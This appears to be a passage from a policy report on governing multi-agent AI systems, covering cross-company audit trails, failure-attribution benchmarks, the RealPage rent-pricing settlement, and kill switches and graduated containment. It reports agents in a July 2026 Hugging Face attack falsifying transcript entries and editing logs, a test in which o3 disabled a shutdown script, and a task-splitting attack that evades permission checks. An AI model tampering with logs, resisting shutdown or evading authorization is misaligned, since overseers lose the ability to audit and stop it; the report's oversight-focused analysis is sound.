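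The record should then identify the exact configuration: the model's version, instructions, tools and settings. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessada-Vial, 2026) compares five commercial platforms for managing AI applications. All five keep versions of the instructions and trace each run, but none offers a fixed snapshot of the whole configuration. Quessada-Vial, who works at the consultancy PwC, proposes a system to fill this gap and so has some interest in finding one. A bank could get much of the benefit by listing every component and its version in one file and recording the file's hash with each decision. This works only if the supplier changes the version number whenever it changes the model.

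A trace identifier connects the records. The bank assigns a number when an application arrives, and every message and tool call about that application includes it, along with a note of which step prompted the call. Engineers have long traced requests through large websites this way. *TRACCIA* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a commercial product that applies OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such traces, to AI agents. This is better evidence that the tools exist than that they work well. For the identifier to stay attached when a request goes to another company and back, both companies must use the same format.

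Delegated authority is the field most often missing from ordinary logs. It should state who gave the agent the task, what the agent may do and when the permission ends. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, points out that an agent may have permission for every step and still produce something that the person it works for has no right to see. For example, one agent might look up salaries, another might look up addresses, and a third might combine them into a list of wealthy households. Tallam, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, cites an attack that splits a request into subtasks that look harmless separately but break the rules together. The attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. Each permission therefore needs a link to the original request.

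Recent designs put the authority into a signed digital token. When one agent delegates to another, it adds an entry to the token that can narrow the permission, and nobody can remove the earlier entries. Tallam reports that checking one such token takes 0.049 milliseconds, so speed is not much of an obstacle. Tallam also reports that the design rejected all 600 attempted attacks in its developer's tests, although real attackers may try methods that those tests did not include.

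Solozobov also wants each agent to record a short reason for its action, such as the policy it consulted and the limits it checked. Models can invent reasons afterwards, as they can in a chain of thought, so ordinary software should record these checks wherever possible. If the bank refuses applicants with a default risk above 15%, a program can compare each applicant's risk with that limit and log the result.

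The record of inputs should list every document and database entry that the agent retrieved, with its date and hash. Even a perfect record can hide an error because, as Solozobov notes, it shows what the system received, which may differ from what it should have received. A refusal based on a credit file that is six months out of date looks just like a sound one, and if the applicant never appeals, the bank has no reason to look again. The bank should therefore compare the inputs for a random sample of refusals with the original sources.

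Finally, the bank has to protect the log. Each record can include the hash of the one before it, so that altering an old entry breaks its link to the next. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the later hashes, but the bank can detect this if it sends the latest hash to an outside party every day. A hash cannot show that an entry was true when it was written, so software that the agents cannot reach should write the log.

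How long to keep the log depends on how long people have to complain. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the logs of high-risk systems. US lenders must generally keep consumer loan applications for 25 months, but an applicant can sue over credit discrimination for up to five years. A drafter who wants the log to be useful in court should require it to be kept for as long as people can sue, at least for refusals.

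### One refused loan, step by step

Suppose the supplier of the scoring model also runs the scoring agent on its own computers, while the bank runs the other three. The bank gives an application the trace identifier L-7731, and the four agents leave these records:

| Step and time | Agent, company and responsible person | Configuration | Authority | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10:02:11 | Intake agent, bank, head of loan operations | I-14 | Read the applicant's documents and write a summary | Payslip and tax return, each with its hash | Monthly salary €2,400 |
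| 2, 10:02:15 | Scoring agent, supplier, head of credit models | S-9 | Score this application once and keep no copy of the data | Summary from step 1; credit file dated 3 May | Default risk 19% |
| 3, 10:02:16 | Fraud agent, bank, fraud manager | F-22 | Check for forgery; may not refuse a loan | Payslip; summary from step 1 | No sign of forgery |
| 4, 10:02:20 | Decision agent, bank, head of consumer lending | D-31 | Approve below 10%, refer from 10% to 15%, refuse above 15% | Results of steps 2 and 3 | Refused |

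The applicant complains, and an investigator works backwards from the decision. The decision agent followed its instructions, because the risk score of 19% was above the 15% limit. The scoring agent had used a salary of €2,400. The investigator opens the payslip, confirms from its hash that nobody has replaced it, and finds a salary of €4,200, so the intake agent had swapped two digits. With the correct salary, the scoring agent puts the risk at 8%, and the bank approves the loan.

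Each missing field would have stopped the investigator at a different point.

| Missing field | Question that nobody could answer |
|---|---|
| Agent and responsible person | Which company produced the figure of 19%, and who has to correct it? |
| Configuration | Did the misreading start with a recent update, so that other applicants need a second look? |
| Trace identifier | Which of the supplier's thousands of scores that morning belonged to this applicant? |
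| Authority | Was the decision agent allowed to refuse, or should it have passed the case to a loan officer? |
| Inputs | Did the payslip show €2,400, or did the intake agent misread it? |
| Time, from synchronised clocks | Did the decision agent wait for the fraud check? |
| Protection against tampering | Did someone change the recorded salary after the complaint? |
| Long enough retention | All of the above, if the applicant complains after the bank has deleted the log |

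Even the complete trace does not show why the scoring model turns a salary of €2,400 into a risk of 19%. To find out, the investigator would need access to the model itself.

### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

This error was easy to find because the trace had four steps and only one false number. Long traces are much harder to search, and researchers have tested whether AI models can do it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues, introduced the first benchmark, usually called Who&When. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), it contains 184 logs of failed tasks, 126 from automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 from a hand-built team. Human experts marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The best of the original methods picked the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only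 14.2% of the time.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the step to find as the earliest one whose error causes the failure. Finding the responsible agent is easier than finding the step, since an agent may act many times and a tool can identify the right agent but the wrong action.

Results have improved, though not enough to settle who is to blame. *DeFA* (2026) had three models read the Who&When logs one step at a time. They found the right agent in 41–47% of cases and the exact step in 22–27%, and came within three steps of it about 60% of the time. Specialised methods can do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports its best step-level results with its own method, which models how an error spreads from one step to the next. But every method it compared was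 still markedly worse at finding the step than the agent. When a model simply screened the 58 hand-built logs, it found the exact step in 11 (19%). With so few logs, small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, is much larger. *ReCast* (2026) describes how its makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept the 12,326 that then failed. They therefore know what caused each failure, whereas the experts who labelled the original logs had to judge the cause. But each failure has a single planted cause, and real failures are often less clear. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers 289 expert-labelled cases that allow for several defensible answers. The refused loan is arguably such a case, because the intake agent misread the salary, the fraud agent had both the payslip and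 the summary but didn't notice the difference, and the bank had decided that no person needed to check.

Sometimes no single agent is at fault. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 traces that found poor coordination and poor system design do as much harm as the errors of individual models. It also describes a promising way to narrow the search for what went wrong, in which a model writes down conditions a correct run should meet and then checks every step against them. At the bank, one condition would be that the salary in the summary matches the payslip.

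For now, such tools only provide leads for a human investigator. A bank that blamed its supplier whenever a tool traced a failure to it would often accuse the wrong company. The investigator can test a lead by changing the suspected step and running the rest again, which is how Who&When Pro created its failures. Because agents do not always give the same answer twice, this takes several runs. If the agents refuse the applicant in 18 of 20 runs with the misread salary and 1 of 20 with the correct one, the misreading is almost certainly the cause. The test is possible only if the bank and the supplier can still run the recorded configurations.

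### What investigators reconstructed after the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a much harder case. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted to a shared message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had not authorised the message board, so nobody had designed its contents as an audit trail.

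The investigators still established that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack. To check how complete their transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and had AI agents search for each one's author. The search found the author and the exact action for 93 messages, probably found the author for six more, and failed for one. The investigators could also trace some of the delegation. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent, in some cases through other agents.

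This success depended on getting the right files. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to these transcripts, and OpenAI later estimated that they covered about 30% of the activity. When METR asked for more, OpenAI supplied nearly every transcript that mentioned the message board. An auditor that had not asked might have written a confident report based on less than a third of the evidence. A rule should therefore let the auditor decide how to select the records, just as an auditor of training data should choose the sample.

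The exact timing was harder to recover. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An error of that size could make an effect appear to come before its cause. The agents' computing environments also reset occasionally, which erased some recent work.

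Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, and it could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI states that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But METR found the false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, so the two accounts conflict unless the graders and monitors use different logs, and a regulator would want to know whether they do. Agents also edited log files they could reach, but this did not change the transcripts, because a separate system recorded them. That is good evidence for keeping logs out of the agents' reach, though the false entries show that the separation was incomplete.

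Nobody could read all this material in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR acknowledges that Sol could have misled the investigators, though they saw no specific sign of this. For a serious incident, a regulator should insist on at least one analysis by an unrelated model.

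Hugging Face had the opposite problem. It had good records of the actions but did not know who was behind them. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports a log of more than 17,000 events but says that the model responsible was still unknown. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after an alert on its own systems. It found credentials among the agents' files that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The two companies had no shared identifier, so they had to rely on traces that the agents happened to leave.

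### A precedent in US securities markets

Stock market regulators have already faced a similar problem. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered in just over half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish their account, partly because they had to combine records from many exchanges and brokers. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020.

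The trail follows an order from the customer to the final trade. Firms report when they receive an order, pass it on, change it, cancel it or carry it out, usually by the next morning. Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. When one broker passes an order to another, both report it and the database matches the two reports, so a false or missing report tends to show up as a mismatch. This double reporting is the feature most worth copying. If the bank and the supplier both recorded the hash of the summary at step 2, neither could later change its version without the other's help.

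The annual budget for running the database reached nearly $250 million, well above early estimates, and firms also pay for their own reporting. In July 2025 a federal appeals court set aside the SEC's plan for dividing the database's costs, which had allowed the exchanges to pass their whole share on to brokers.

Privacy has been just as contentious, because the database covers the trades of investors who are not suspected of wrongdoing. Investors sued in 2024, arguing that collecting this data is an unconstitutional search. The SEC had agreed in 2020 to leave out Social Security numbers, and in February 2025 it stopped requiring names, addresses and years of birth for most individuals. Regulators can still use a code to link a customer's orders and ask the broker for the customer's name.

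The precedent is a stronger argument for common identifiers and synchronised clocks than for a central database. Share orders come in a few standard forms, whereas agents exchange free text, which would be far more revealing and harder to match. A regulator could instead require each firm to keep its own records in a common format and hand them over on request. This would be slower in a crisis but much cheaper, and it would avoid storing all the records in one place where thieves could steal them. A central database might still make sense for a narrow class of events, such as payments between agents of different firms.

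### Confidentiality, privacy, storage and outsiders

Companies need to share only the trace identifier, the version number, the authority and the hashes, while each keeps the rest for a regulator to inspect. This answers the objection they will raise, that a shared trail exposes their secrets. The supplier doesn't have to show the bank its model's instructions, and the bank doesn't have to show the supplier its refusal threshold. Solozobov's scheme doesn't require the model's private reasoning either.

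A large model company may refuse even this much, as Solozobov acknowledges, and a small bank cannot force it to comply. The bank can still record everything it sends and receives. For decisions as important as loans, a legislature could forbid the use of agents whose suppliers refuse to keep records.

Surveillance is a more serious concern, because a detailed trail shows what people asked for, earned and owed, and employees or hackers could misuse it. The bank can replace names with codes, keep the key separately and log every search of the trail. But removing names protects people less than it used to. Tallam cites a study in which AI agents with web search identified particular people from anonymised interviews. Hashed values can also be worked out, because someone could hash every plausible salary and look for a match. The bank can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each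 item before hashing it.

The most effective protection is to collect less. A bank could keep full records of refusals and a random sample of approvals, but only the identifiers and outcomes of other approvals. Some intrusion would remain, which is a good reason to keep detailed records only for decisions that can seriously harm someone, and not for tasks such as suggesting recipes.

Storage is a minor cost for most firms. If each step takes 20 kilobytes, 50,000 applications with four steps each would need 4 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Even 1,300 transcripts of five million tokens each would need about 26 gigabytes as plain text. Images and recordings take more space, but a firm can store each document once and refer to it by its hash. The Hugging Face investigation suggests that reading the records costs far more than keeping them. This strengthens the case for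 a common format, because investigators would spend less time working out what each entry means.

Some agents will never join the scheme, because criminals won't register theirs and an applicant might use a personal agent that carries no identifier. The bank can treat these agents much like anonymous visitors to its website, recording what they do at the boundary and giving them few permissions. It could accept documents from an unknown agent but require a verified person to sign the loan. The trail would stop at the boundary, as Hugging Face's did, but the bank would still know which of its own agents had acted on the unknown agent's message.

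Many respectable agents are hard to identify too. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, examined 30 widely used agents. According to Particle.news' *MIT Index Finds AI Agents Proliferating With High Autonomy*, 21 do not disclose that they are automated, and many imitate human web traffic. Only seven publish a stable identifying label or set of internet addresses that websites could use to recognise them.

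The index found little public evidence about safety either. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the 30 agents had formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself. *AI Agent Safety Transparency Gap* (2026) adds that 25 disclosed no internal safety results and 23 showed no sign of outside testing. These counts cover only public information, so some companies may have run tests without publishing them. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% had replied by publication, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*.

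The survey is about a year old, and some of these agents have changed since. But a bank that receives a message from an unfamiliar agent may still be unable to find out whose it is. Requiring developers to give each agent a stable, verifiable identifier would be a cheap first step. Without one, most of the other fields in the trail are of little use across company boundaries.

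## Limiting connections and stopping agents

An audit trail usually helps only after the harm has happened. A regulator can also limit the connections between AI systems in advance, or make sure somebody can stop agents while they are running. Limits set in advance have the advantage of applying even if nobody has noticed a problem. The most detailed example so far comes from a US antitrust case about rents.

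### The RealPage settlement

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to apartment landlords. The US government and several states sued the company in 2024. Their complaint, reprinted in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), alleges that competing landlords gave RealPage private data every night, including the rents tenants actually paid and the number of rental applicants. RealPage's software combined the data and sent each landlord recommended prices every day. By its own estimate, the company had at least 80% of the market. It told one landlord that competitors' data could show when to raise a rent by $50 instead of $10. If the allegations are right, the software linked the landlords' prices even where the landlords never spoke to each other.

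RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) distinguishes training a model from running it to produce a price. Its terms cover all three things that structural rules govern: where the training data comes from, how RealPage designs its models, and what information passes between rivals.

RealPage may train its pricing models on competing landlords' private data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from a lease still in effect. If a tenant signs a 12-month lease on 1 June 2025, the models cannot learn from it before June 2026. RealPage may treat any copy of its database that is at least 16 months old as free of current leases. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) justifies this by noting that only about 7% of US leases run longer than 12 months. RealPage may use even old data on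 rivals' rents to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer. It must also retrain any model that has already learned from forbidden data.

The rule on model design bars any new model trained on rivals' private data from distinguishing one part of the country from another. It allows RealPage's three existing models to distinguish between states, but not between smaller areas. The Department of Justice reasons that landlords compete within a metropolitan area and that states tend to be larger, so a statewide pattern reveals little about local rivals. The reasoning is weaker for the District of Columbia, which the judgment counts as a state although it is smaller than the metropolitan area around it.

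The rules on exchanging information are the strictest. When calculating a price, the software may use public data and the landlord's own private data, but generally not the private data of rivals. RealPage may not show one landlord another's private data through the software, even if it has averaged the figures or removed the names. It may not collect private data for pricing through phone surveys, or let customers discuss pricing strategy at its user meetings. There are two main exceptions. If a building has less than two years of records and its owner has nothing comparable, the software may use data from a building in another metropolitan area. RealPage may also still use some surveys from before October 2024.

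A court-appointed monitor can read the code, obtain documents on how RealPage trained the models and interview staff, whom the company may not punish for talking. This is much better access than most AI auditors have. RealPage pays for the monitoring. The monitor serves for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years unless the government ends it after four. However, the monitor's reports go to the government and are generally confidential, so tenants may never learn what they contain.

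The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition, doubts that the terms will be enough. RealPage may still collect private data, and landlords may type in what they have learned about their competitors. The judgment keeps that information out of training and away from other landlords, but it can still influence the price recommended to the landlord who entered it. The institute also finds the definition of a competing property ambiguous. On one reading, the ban would not cover landlords who use the pricing software, which would defeat its purpose. The government's explanation supports the stricter reading, but a drafter should make such a point clear in the rule itself.

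The institute's most serious objection is that a shared formula can align prices without any private data. RealPage could recommend a 20% increase to every landlord in a city. Each landlord would know that the others had probably received similar advice, so each could safely raise rents by 10%. The settlement requires RealPage to let landlords reject its advice and bars it from rewarding them for accepting, but they can still use the same software. The institute therefore wants the government to monitor rents as well as code. It also cites evidence that rents fell faster where such software was common and demand looked weak, so keeping recent data out of the models could hurt tenants too.

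A federal court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), and the Department of Justice (2026) referred to the judgment as entered in a July filing. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. North Carolina's attorney general confirmed to the Charlotte broadcaster WSOC-TV that the settlement binds only RealPage and the federal government, and that the state's own case continues. By mid-September RealPage was arguing that the settlement made the states' claims pointless, and the states disputed this, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

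A similar rule could apply to agents that set interest rates. They could learn from other banks' past loans but not see the rates those banks plan to offer. The limit should cover only rivals' prices and plans. It would need to exempt credit files, because a bank that cannot see an applicant's current debts may lend more than the applicant can repay.

### Pricing laws in California and New York

California's AB 325 has applied to pricing algorithms in every industry since 1 January 2026. Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains that the law covers "common" algorithms, which have at least two users and use competitors' data. The text, set out in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16729*, forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or while coercing somebody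 to adopt its recommended price.

The law defines the software by its structure but prohibits only certain behaviour. Two landlords may use the same software and the same data as long as there is no unlawful agreement or coercion. The bill originally aimed to ban algorithms that rely on competitors' private data, but lawmakers dropped this, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025). The narrower law is less likely to restrict harmless software. It is also harder to enforce, because an investigator can find a data feed by reading code but has to prove an agreement from people's conduct.

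New York went further by passing what Multifamily Dive (2026) describes as the first statewide ban on using pricing algorithms to set residential rents. HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025) reports that the law took effect on 15 December 2025 and applies to landlords who use such programs and to companies that license software with a coordinating function. According to Newsday, the law covers software that recommends rents, renewal terms or ideal occupancy levels.

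RealPage sued before the law took effect, and by the end of September 2026 it had won a preliminary injunction. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge considered the company "marginally" likely to prove that the law regulates speech protected by the First Amendment. Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that the injunction blocks only part of the law. In October the state asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*). RealPage opposed the request, which was still pending late that month.

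A ban on recommended rents invites this challenge because a recommendation is information that one company gives another. A limit on the data going into the software might be easier to defend but isn't certain to survive. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records in marketing drugs to doctors. The RealPage settlement avoids the problem because the company agreed to its terms, but for the same reason it doesn't bind RealPage's competitors.

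### How many connections are too many

A rule can also limit how many connections each agent has, which affects whether bad behaviour spreads. Agents in Vaid's experiments often copied cheating they had seen. Suppose each affected agent reaches 8 others and passes the behaviour on 20% of the time. It then causes 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 new cases on average, so each round is larger than the last, and ten affected agents would lead to about 105 new cases in the fifth round. If each agent reaches only 4 others, the average falls to 0.8. Ten affected agents then lead to about three new cases in the fifth round, and the behaviour dies out after reaching about 50 agents, including the original ten.

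The simple average number of connections is misleading when a few agents, called hubs, have far more than the rest. Suppose a network has 1,000 agents, of which 980 reach 2 others each and 20 hubs reach 102 each. Suppose also that an agent that picks up a behaviour passes it, on average, to a fifth of the agents it reaches. Agents reach 4 others on average, and a case with 4 connections would cause an average of 0.8 more, so a regulator might expect the behaviour to die out. But hubs also receive more messages. If every agent hears from as many others as it reaches, 51% of all messages go to a hub. A hub passes the behaviour to about 20 agents and an ordinary agent to 0.4, so an average new case causes 0.51 × 20.4 + 0.49 × 0.4, or about 10.6 more cases.

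A cap on the most connected agents would be a much better rule than a cap on the average number of connections. Halving every agent's connections would still leave 5.3 new cases per affected agent. Limiting the 20 hubs to 10 connections each, while leaving the other 980 agents unchanged, would reduce that number to about 0.55.

A shared store of information can also be a hub. The unauthorised message board in the Hugging Face attack connected everyone who read it, and memory shared by a bank's agents can do the same. The operator could let agents read such a store but allow only a few to write to it, or have someone check new entries before other agents see them. These calculations describe only the start of an outbreak and assume a fixed chance of copying. The actual chance depends on the model and the task, so the operator has to measure it and leave a wide margin.

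### What automated trading can teach

Programs that react to each other faster than people can follow have traded in financial markets for decades. Their best-known failure is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. US regulators traced part of it to a fund manager's program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast-trading firms bought some of the contracts, then traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The futures exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and prices stopped falling and began to recover.

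Individual shares had no such coordinated pause. Many firms' systems automatically stopped trading when prices moved sharply, which protected each firm. Together, these stops removed so many buyers and sellers that some shares traded at one cent and others at about $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. People still dispute the causes of the crash, and US prosecutors later charged a London trader, saying his fake orders had contributed to it. Even so, the crash suggests that stopping AI agents without coordination could also cause harm. If twenty banks bought the same monitoring software and it stopped all their loan agents on the same morning, applicants would have nowhere to apply.

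Regulators have since required several controls. EU rules make firms test trading programs away from the live market, then release them with limits, such as a cap on the number of orders. Each firm must have a kill function that can cancel all its unfilled orders at once, and its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. In the United States, exchanges keep trades in each share within a price band, which for most large companies is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

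These controls can go wrong. In 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after an update failed to reach one of its eight servers. Staff then removed the new code from the other seven, which made those servers malfunction too. On 24 August 2015 nearly 1,300 trading pauses in the US made it hard to price funds that held the paused shares. China introduced market-wide trading pauses in January 2016 and withdrew them within days, apparently because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped.

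Most agent networks lack several features that make trading controls work. An exchange can monitor prices, but no single, easily understood number shows whether a group of loan agents is behaving well. Every order passes through the exchange's own computers, whereas an agent may have a browser, an email account and links to other agents. Exchanges can cancel trades, but nobody can recall leaked private data. Traders can also use a pause to read the news and reconsider. An agent restarted with the same instructions and memory will probably carry on as before, so somebody must find the cause of the problem before restarting it.

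Unlike ordinary trading programs, AI agents may try to avoid a kill function. In 2025 the research group Palisade Research reported that, in a staged test, OpenAI's o3, a model now well out of date, sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The result is still a good reason to keep the means of stopping agents where they cannot reach it.

### Ways to intervene in a running network

The first step is to work out how many actions agents can take before anyone intervenes. If a bank runs 200 agents that each take 6 actions a minute, and detecting a problem takes 5 minutes, they take 200 × 6 × 5 = 6,000 actions before they are stopped. A loan officer who needed ten minutes to review each one would take 1,000 hours. Detection within five seconds, the time allowed for alerts in EU trading, would cut the total to 100 actions. Slowing the agents to one action a minute, with detection still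 taking five minutes, would cut it to 1,000. A delay works even better for actions that are hard to undo. If the bank holds refusal letters for an hour, it can stop the agents before any wrongful refusal among the 6,000 actions is posted.

An operator can then choose among six steps, which run roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

| Step | Who needs the power | What it breaks downstream | How to undo a false alarm |
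|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The operator, through software the agent cannot change | Cases pile up with staff or other agents | Restore the saved permissions and work through the queue |
| Slow the rate | The operator, or the supplier running the model | Other agents stop waiting and may repeat their requests | Raise the limit gradually, so that the backlog doesn't arrive at once |
| Isolate | Whoever controls each link, including partner firms | Agents waiting for a reply stall or carry on without it | Reconnect, and recheck messages that have gone out of date |
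| Revoke identity | Whoever issued the agent's credentials | Tasks the agent delegated, and any agent that shares its credentials | Issue new credentials to the agent and those it delegated to |
| Return to an earlier version | The supplier for the model, the operator for instructions and memory | Recent work, and agents that expect the newer version's format | Reinstall the newer version and restore lost work from the log |
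| Shut down | The operator and the supplier, and a regulator in an emergency | Half-finished transactions and unsaved evidence | Restart from a saved copy and check every unfinished transaction |

The column on downstream effects deserves the most attention before an incident. If the bank isolates its fraud agent, the decision agent will receive no fraud report, and it must treat the missing report as a reason to wait, not as a sign that the documents are genuine. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that an action should go ahead only if every control that applies to it has approved it. That is sensible for loans, but it could do harm where delay is dangerous, as with an agent that passes on hospital alarms. The operator therefore has to choose a default for each link.

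Tallam's design also makes narrow interventions easier. Besides allowing or blocking an action, the system can pause the agent, refer the action to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the details of the action, defer it until some condition holds, or reverse it. Its response depends partly on what the agent has already done, so an agent that has read a confidential file might lose the right to send messages outside the company. Because delegation can only narrow an agent's authority, removing a permission at the top of the chain also removes it from every agent below, provided the system checks the whole chain at every action. So far, Tallam has tested only the core of the software, not a full system with live agents.

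An operator can revoke one agent's identity without affecting others only if each agent has its own. Returning an agent to an earlier version doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending letters. Other agents may still remember what it told them, and the operator may have to clear those memories too, or the old behaviour could come back. Before shutting an agent down, the operator should save its memory and working files where possible, because investigators may otherwise never find out what it was doing.

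A bank can stop sending cases to a supplier's scoring agent, but it cannot stop that agent from serving other banks. Its contract should therefore set a deadline for the supplier to respond to a stop request, and someone at each company should have authority to act at night. The supplier can shut the agent down, but doing so may halt lending at twenty banks. A regulator needs its own power to stop agents mainly for failures that involve several companies, where each may wait for another to act first. An emergency order should expire after a short time unless the regulator can justify renewing it, which limits the damage from a mistake.

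### Graduated containment

Even a low rate of false alarms matters, because monitors check so often. A monitor that checks the bank's agents every minute and gives a false alarm in 1 check out of 1,000 would produce about ten false alarms a week. If each one shut down lending for two hours, the bank would lose about twenty hours of lending a week. Most applicants would hardly notice if each alarm instead only sent refusals to a loan officer for those two hours.

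De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues at Santander propose containing agents in stages. The first stage is closer monitoring, followed by lowering the agent's authority, confining it to a sandbox, and finally shutting it down in a controlled way. Their proposal has five levels of authority. At the lowest, a person reviews every output before it takes effect. At the highest, people review the agent's work only afterwards, and the team would allow this only in well-understood areas without catastrophic risks.

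By design, a violation or a change in the whole group's behaviour can lower an agent's level of authority at once, but raising it again requires a person's approval and, for important decisions, an independent check. An agent that keeps coming close to its limits can also trigger a response before it breaks any rule. Some powers, such as access to payments, need their own fixed limits, because an otherwise low risk score could hide the danger they pose.

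The team tested the idea in its lending simulation. With local checks alone, the gap in approval rates between two groups of applicants grew to 41 percentage points. Containment started whenever the gap exceeded 5 points. It lowered the authority of a tenth of the components and applied a correction proportional to the gap. With containment, the gap stayed at about 5.2 points.

The result shows that a correction can work if it acts directly on an accurately measured gap but not, as the team acknowledges, that a bank could measure the gap so well. A bank can see which applicants have short credit histories, but US law generally forbids it to ask about race for loans other than mortgages, so it might have to estimate it. The simulation also left out delays and the cost to the business.

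De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues name three conditions for containment to work. The agents' important actions have to pass through a point where software can block them, the harm has to show up in something measurable, and the response has to come before serious damage. They say a firm should narrow or abandon the scheme where these conditions aren't met. A regulator could test this by having a bank plant a harmless fault in a copy of its system, then timing how long staff take to notice it, contain it and return to normal.

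### Designing the market around the agents

All these steps require an operator who can see the network, and there may be none when the agents belong to many firms. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., December 2025), which addresses this case, argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, might first appear in a group of narrower agents that combine their skills rather than in a single model. Safety work aimed at one model at a time could miss it.

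One proposal is for agents to deal with each other inside controlled virtual markets, called sandbox economies. These markets could be closed to the outside world or allow only approved kinds of transactions with it. Agents would have verifiable identities and reputations that are hard to fake, and the market's rules would make it costly to harm others. For example, a loan market could charge lenders' agents for each document they demand, to discourage them from asking applicants for more than they need. Circuit breakers like those on financial exchanges would halt activity when measurements passed set limits.

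Requiring agents to trade through approved markets would give agent networks some of what exchanges have, above all a single place through which transactions pass. This suits payments, loans and purchases, where the parties already accept common rules. It is less suited to agents that browse the open web or write code. Firms could also avoid a strict market by letting their agents deal with each other elsewhere. A regulator could counter this by refusing legal protection to certain contracts that agents make outside an approved market.

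A shared market would also be a hub, so a fault in its software or reputation scores would affect every agent that used it. Its operator would see the private offers of competing firms, much as RealPage saw the rents of competing landlords, and could use them to align prices. A law that required agents to trade through such a market would need to limit what the operator may learn from their data and pass on to their rivals.

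## What current laws and bills cover

Several laws and bills regulate an AI system's architecture, training data or connections to other systems, as well as its outputs. No law in force in December 2026 requires AI agents to deal with each other through approved markets. A drafter building on these laws and bills needs to know how strict each one is, who checks compliance and whether it applies yet. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest, but its strictest duties do not apply yet.

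### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act applies its heaviest duties to systems for certain high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or judging whether a person is creditworthy. These duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or uses it under its own name. Before release, the provider must write the technical documentation set out in Annex IV. The documentation must describe the system's architecture and explain "how software components build on or feed into each other". It must also record which pre-trained models and tools came from other companies, how the system interacts with other AI systems, and where the training data came from.

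An Annex IV file on the bank's workflow would contain the answers to many of an assessor's questions about coupling. But the public will not see it. Providers of credit systems assess their own compliance, so no outsider has to read the file before the system is released. A national authority (for a bank, usually the financial supervisor) can later demand the file and the training data, and it can demand the source code only if documents and tests have proved insufficient. If the system breaks the rules, the authority can order the provider to correct it or take it off the market.

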